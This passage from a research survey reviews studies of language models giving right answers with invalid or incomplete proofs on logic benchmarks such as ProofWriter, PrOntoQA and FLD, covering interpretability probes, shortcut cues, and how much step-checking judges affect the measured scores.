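A probe could read the joined pairs almost perfectly after the first layer and hardly at all before it, which supports the first part of this account. To test the climbing, Brinkmann and colleagues used a method called *causal scrubbing*. If the third layer finds the point two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same point in that position, however different they are otherwise. The researchers made such swaps for each layer, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links.

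For longer paths, the network climbs from several points at once, stores the partial paths at otherwise unneeded positions in the text, and then joins them. Replacing the stored paths had no effect on paths of up to four links and almost none at five, but did considerable damage beyond that. In hard cases, the network also uses a shortcut: it favours points with further branches over dead ends, which is often right on a long path. So the same network can use real deduction on short problems and add a guess on long ones, much as BERT may do on SimpleLogic.

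### Choosing the proof before writing it

Two later studies apply similar methods to general-purpose language models. *A Implies B* (2024) examines Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models on short puzzles with two rules and three facts, such as "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true." The models write a brief proof and then the value of the variable they were asked about. The researchers looked at what happens just before the models write the first word of the proof. For a question about C, that word should be "A", because A is the true fact that makes C true.

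The researchers changed the question from one variable to another, copied activations between the two versions, and checked which attention heads pushed the model towards the other version's first word. In all three models, they found four groups of heads. One finds the relevant rule, another carries that information forward, a third looks up the facts, and the last selects the fact to write first. They also replaced everything outside these groups to check that the groups were sufficient.

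The models do much of the deduction before they write any of the proof, so the proof's first step records a choice they have already made. The experiment measured only the choice of the first word, so the models could still use the written steps to work out the final value. Small three-layer networks that the researchers trained only on these puzzles were almost perfectly accurate, but their internal steps were much harder to separate, so a small model may not divide up the work the way a large one does.

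In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models answer "True" or "False" immediately, without a written proof, on questions such as whether "not A or not B" is true given the values of A and B. When the researchers blanked out different parts of the input at different layers, the facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question near the end. This order stayed the same when the facts came after the expression in the text, so word order alone doesn't explain it.

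Chen and colleagues made each question into a pair by flipping one fact so that the answer changed, and analysed only the pairs in which a model got both versions right, which leaves out every failure. Qwen3-8B got both right in 75.4% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in 38.4%. Independent guesses would get both right a quarter of the time, so some of Llama's correct pairs may be lucky guesses. None of these studies examines a network's internal workings when it gives a right answer and writes a wrong proof, so they show that implicit deduction can happen, but not how often it accounts for the mismatches in PRover's or ProofWriter's scores.

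## Large pretrained models on the same tasks

PRover, ProofWriter and the other small models learned to write proofs from thousands of rule-reasoning examples. A general-purpose language model can try the same questions after reading a few worked examples in its instructions (the *prompt*) or after further training on the task (*fine-tuning*). Researchers have found that these models also give right answers with faulty steps, though the rate depends heavily on how the steps are checked.

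A prompted model writes its steps as ordinary sentences, so someone has to work out what each sentence means before checking it. The model usually writes these steps before its answer, so the answer can depend on them, which was impossible in PRover and all-at-once ProofWriter. It can also answer many questions from its pretraining alone. If a theory contains the rules that cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals, the model can answer that a cat is a mammal without using either rule.

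### PrOntoQA

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), Saparov and He introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset that uses made-up categories to try to keep models from relying on prior knowledge. Each question asks whether a named individual has some property, and it has exactly one proof, so a model can't lose credit for finding a different one. For comparison, some versions use real categories, with either true or false statements about them.

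A program translates each sentence the model writes back into logic and grades it. These examples use real categories, for readability:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Strictly valid | Fae is a cat, and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore |
| Broadly valid | Cats are carnivores, and carnivores are mammals, so cats are mammals |
| Invalid | Fae is a cat and a carnivore, so every carnivore is a cat |

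A strictly valid step uses only the kind of inference found in the reference proofs. A broadly valid step needs another rule of logic. In this case, it merges two rules, which Vompa and Tammet's networks may also do internally. A valid step can also be *misleading*. For example, "Fae is a mammal" is true but doesn't help the model show that Fae is not herbivorous.

A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the theory to the conclusion, so it can still contain invalid steps outside that path.

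Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 in September 2022, in 48 experiments of 400 questions each. Only one version, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It did well on one-step and three-step questions. On five-step questions with invented categories, it did no better than chance when the theory's sentences came in the reverse of the order the proof needed.

The model's individual steps were mostly sound. On five-step questions with invented categories, 93.2% of steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid (the published figures add up to slightly more than 100%). When Saparov and He looked for the first departure from the reference in each failed proof, they most often found a valid but misleading step from which the model failed to recover. They conclude that planning a proof is harder for the model than making a single inference. Similarly, most of FaiRR's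 errors came from choosing when to stop, not from drawing a wrong conclusion.

Saparov and He also compared answer accuracy with proof accuracy across the experiments. The two were poorly correlated when every step had to match the reference, and better correlated when the model could skip or merge steps. They conclude that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning, and that the most lenient proof score is the most appropriate one. The argument is partly circular, because they recommend each score on the grounds that it agrees with the other. They also compare averages, in which correct answers with wrong proofs can offset wrong answers with correct proofs.

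With real categories and true statements, text-davinci-002 did much better, and its accuracy didn't fall between three steps and five. It could skip steps by using facts from its pretraining. Similarly, near-perfect scores on familiar arithmetic problems can hide a weakness in multi-step work. *DEDUCE* (Pandey, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) changed the numbers in familiar word problems that the models had answered almost perfectly. On the new versions, the models' intermediate results became 15% to 30% less accurate as the number of steps rose from one to five.

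### Right labels and wrong proofs on ProofWriter

ProofWriter's theories are fictional, so prior knowledge is less useful, but the dataset has its own shortcuts. The hand check in *LAMBADA* covered 50 depth-5 questions answered by PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters. All the labels were right, but only 28% of the proofs were correct, and 48% relied on invented facts or rules. With a sample this small, the true share of faulty proofs could be between about 58% and 83%.

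Most of the inventions led directly to the right answer. Asked whether the bear likes the cow, PaLM wrote that this was one of the given facts. It was not, but one of the rules ends in "then the bear likes the cow". Such a match is a good cue, because among questions that need at least one rule, 9.2% repeat the conclusion of some rule word for word, and 98.9% of those are provable. The word "not" is another cue, because most statements that contain it are false in this version of the data, which leaves out unprovable questions.

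*LAMBADA* takes this as a sign that PaLM exploits such cues. That would explain how PaLM can be right so often with so few correct proofs, but the paper doesn't test whether accuracy falls when the cues are removed. PaLM might also have invented a fact first and then based its answer on it, which would produce the same text as exploiting the cues.

### Sorting right answers by their proofs

*LAMBADA*'s hand check was too slow to repeat for many models. For *Beyond Correctness*, the researchers automated it and applied it to ten models available by 2025, from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 1,083 questions, including 344 depth-5 questions from ProofWriter. GPT-4o translated the theory and the model's steps into formal logic, and a theorem prover checked which steps were true given the theory. It then checked whether the true steps together proved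 the conclusion. Right answers fall into four groups:

| | The true steps prove the conclusion | The true steps do not prove it |
|---|---|---|
| **All steps true** | Sound proof | Incomplete proof |
| **Some steps false or unsupported** | Proof with a stray error | No proof |

Some incomplete proofs accompanied answers that were right by coincidence. For the statement "Fiona is not big", GPT-3.5 generated an argument that *Anne* is big, but its answer was correct. Models also tended to answer "false" when uncertain, which can produce a right answer without any proof.

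DeepSeek-R1 gave a right answer with a fully sound proof on more than 96% of questions from a later, more varied version of PrOntoQA. General models such as Llama 3.1 8B answered these questions with similar accuracy but often without a valid proof. ProofWriter was harder, and even the reasoning models sometimes gave proofs that were incomplete or contained errors.

GPT-4o showed the opposite mismatch on one ProofWriter question, where it correctly derived that Bob is green and therefore white but then gave the wrong final answer. The first section illustrated the same error with an invented answer about Charlie.

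The test is lenient in that it checks whether each step follows from the theory as a whole, not from the steps before it. As the researchers describe it, a model that wrote only "Charlie is quiet" would pass, since the statement is true and proves itself. The share of sound proofs is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of complete derivations.

### Requiring every step to be valid

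The researchers behind *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* used a much stricter standard. They checked whether each step follows from the premises it uses, and counted a chain of reasoning only if every step passed. They measured answer accuracy on 1,100 questions from FLD, a synthetic logic dataset, with proofs of up to 19 steps:

| Model | Right answers | Every step valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 58.3 | 7.6 |
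| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 77.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 41.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 71.0 | 27.6 |

If both columns cover the same questions, subtracting one from the other gives the minimum share of questions that a model answers correctly with at least one invalid step. For GPT-4o, this minimum is 51% of all questions, or 87% of its right answers. For DeepSeek-R1, it is 64% of all questions, or 83% of its right answers.

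These figures sound worse than they are, because one bad step makes the whole chain count as failed, as it did with the maze traces. Many of the failed chains could also contain a complete proof, which the *Beyond Correctness* test would have detected despite the error.

Fine-tuning on English proofs, mostly from FLD itself, improved both scores. For Llama, the minimum share of right answers with an invalid step fell from 89% to 39%. The model had learned to write valid steps, but more of its proofs contained conclusions it never used. Only 8.5% of its chains used every conclusion they derived, down from 17.4% before fine-tuning.

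### Results from 2026

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* covers two newer models, both small and built for speed. Each answered 500 questions from ProofWriter at depth 5 and 500 from FLD, half of them provable and half disprovable, so guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Dataset | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | ProofWriter | 72.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 66.1 | 77.0 |
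| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | ProofWriter | 62.4 | 61.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 74.8 | 87.5 |

The researchers scored the written steps with ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures that estimate, for example, how closely the steps match the problem and whether any of them contradicts it. A step can score well on both and still not follow from anything, so ROSCOE scores don't measure how many right answers had an invalid proof.

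The same researchers also tested whether four models write better steps when given the correct answer, using four datasets of reading, commonsense and arithmetic problems. The steps improved on one dataset, got slightly worse on another, and showed no consistent change on the other two. So a model that settles on the right answer early won't necessarily write a good proof for it. None of these datasets involves rule reasoning, but all-at-once ProofWriter also put bad proofs after right answers.

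*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) has models write proofs in a very simple formal language, which avoids the problem of interpreting sentences. A program tolerates small slips in notation and finds the first real error. The paper tests 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%.

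Arkoudas and Batzoglou found another kind of inconsistency in proof writing, where there is no separate answer for the proof to disagree with. Models often made an invalid inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when asked about it separately. ProofWriter similarly rejected some of the steps in its own deeper proofs.

Much stronger models have appeared since most of these tests were run. The low scores are evidence about how answers and proofs can disagree, but weak evidence about how well the best models of late 2026 reason.

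### How much the judge matters

DeepSeek-R1 produced sound proofs for over 96% of questions in one study and fully valid chains for 13% in another. The two studies used different questions and judged validity by different standards. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a 2025 survey, describes several definitions of a valid step. Some require the step to follow from earlier steps, while others require only that it not contradict them.

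Even with an agreed definition, each checking method has its own errors. PrOntoQA's parser is exact, but it works only on templated sentences and marks as wrong anything it can't parse. A language model can translate freer text for a theorem prover, but the translation can fail. In *Beyond Correctness*, the system couldn't evaluate about 1% of the ProofWriter answers and 32% of those from FOLIO, a dataset of logic questions in more natural English.

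It is simpler to ask a language model directly whether each step is correct. The *Beyond Correctness* researchers compared this with their own method on 600 answers that they had labelled by hand. The scores are macro F1, which gives equal weight to true, false and unsupported steps however common each kind is:

| Judge | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and theorem prover | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
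| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

By contrast, GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, agreed with people on more than 98% of 200 steps. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because high accuracy is weak evidence that a judge can find errors unless the test includes plenty of them. If 98 of 100 steps are valid and a judge labels all 100 valid, its accuracy is 98%, but its macro F1 over the two categories is only about 49% because it finds neither of the invalid steps.

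The two language-model judges in the table also tended to reject true statements that took several inferences to reach. The study counted these rejections as mistakes, but someone who wanted each step to make a single inference might agree with them. The language models did much better on 200 PrOntoQA proofs, some intact and some with clear errors planted by the researchers. GPT-4o classified 81% of the proofs correctly and DeepSeek-R1 90%, compared with 99% for the theorem prover.

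Human-written proofs aren't a perfect standard either. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) tested 386 human-written proofs for FOLIO questions, using a language model to translate the steps and a logic solver to check them. Only 202 (52%) passed. Of the 230 steps that didn't follow from the premises cited for them, 191 did follow from the full set of premises, so the writers had usually reached a correct conclusion but left out part of the support. Of the other 39 steps, 21 were human reasoning errors and the rest came from faulty translations or mistakes in the dataset.

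Iterative ProofWriter probably makes the same kind of mistake when it derives the right fact but cites the wrong premises. A judge that considers only the cited premises will reject such a step, but one that considers the whole theory will accept it. For the human proofs, the verdict on 83% of the failed steps depends solely on which premises the judge considers.

### What carries over from the small models

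The order in which a proof is written has much the same effect in large pretrained models as in small trained transformers. *LAMBADA* also prompted PaLM to reason backwards, from the question to the facts. PaLM's answers were about as accurate overall as with forward reasoning, but its proofs were much worse. Gontier and colleagues had found the same pattern in small transformers trained on kinship puzzles.

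The small models' ability to answer without writing any steps carries over less well to large pretrained models. RuleTaker answered nearly all its deep questions correctly that way, while GPT-5.4-nano did much better on ProofWriter when it wrote out its steps. Written steps can therefore help the larger model more. This doesn't show that RuleTaker reasons better, because it had trained on the same kind of theory, with the same shortcuts. When Bao and colleagues intervened by supplying a correct proof, many of the answers also changed.

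It is less clear whether fine-tuning on proofs improves a large model's internal deduction, as it did for Vompa and Tammet's networks. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* used a probe to find how early the right answer becomes readable from the model's activations. On problems with 10 to 20 steps, this happened about eight steps before the end, with or without fine-tuning. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly improves the writing of steps. However, the measure is weak, because a probe that always predicted "true" would be right from the start on half the problems and never on the other half, which averages to about seven steps before the end.

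All-at-once ProofWriter and prompted models differ most on unprovable questions. These were the easiest for ProofWriter, which only had to write "None". A prompted model has to explain in words why no proof exists, and *LAMBADA* found that PaLM did this poorly, since there is no natural chain of steps to write. *LAMBADA* left these questions out of its manual check of proofs. *Beyond Correctness* and *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* also exclude them from their ProofWriter questions, so there is little evidence about how large models justify the answer "unknown".
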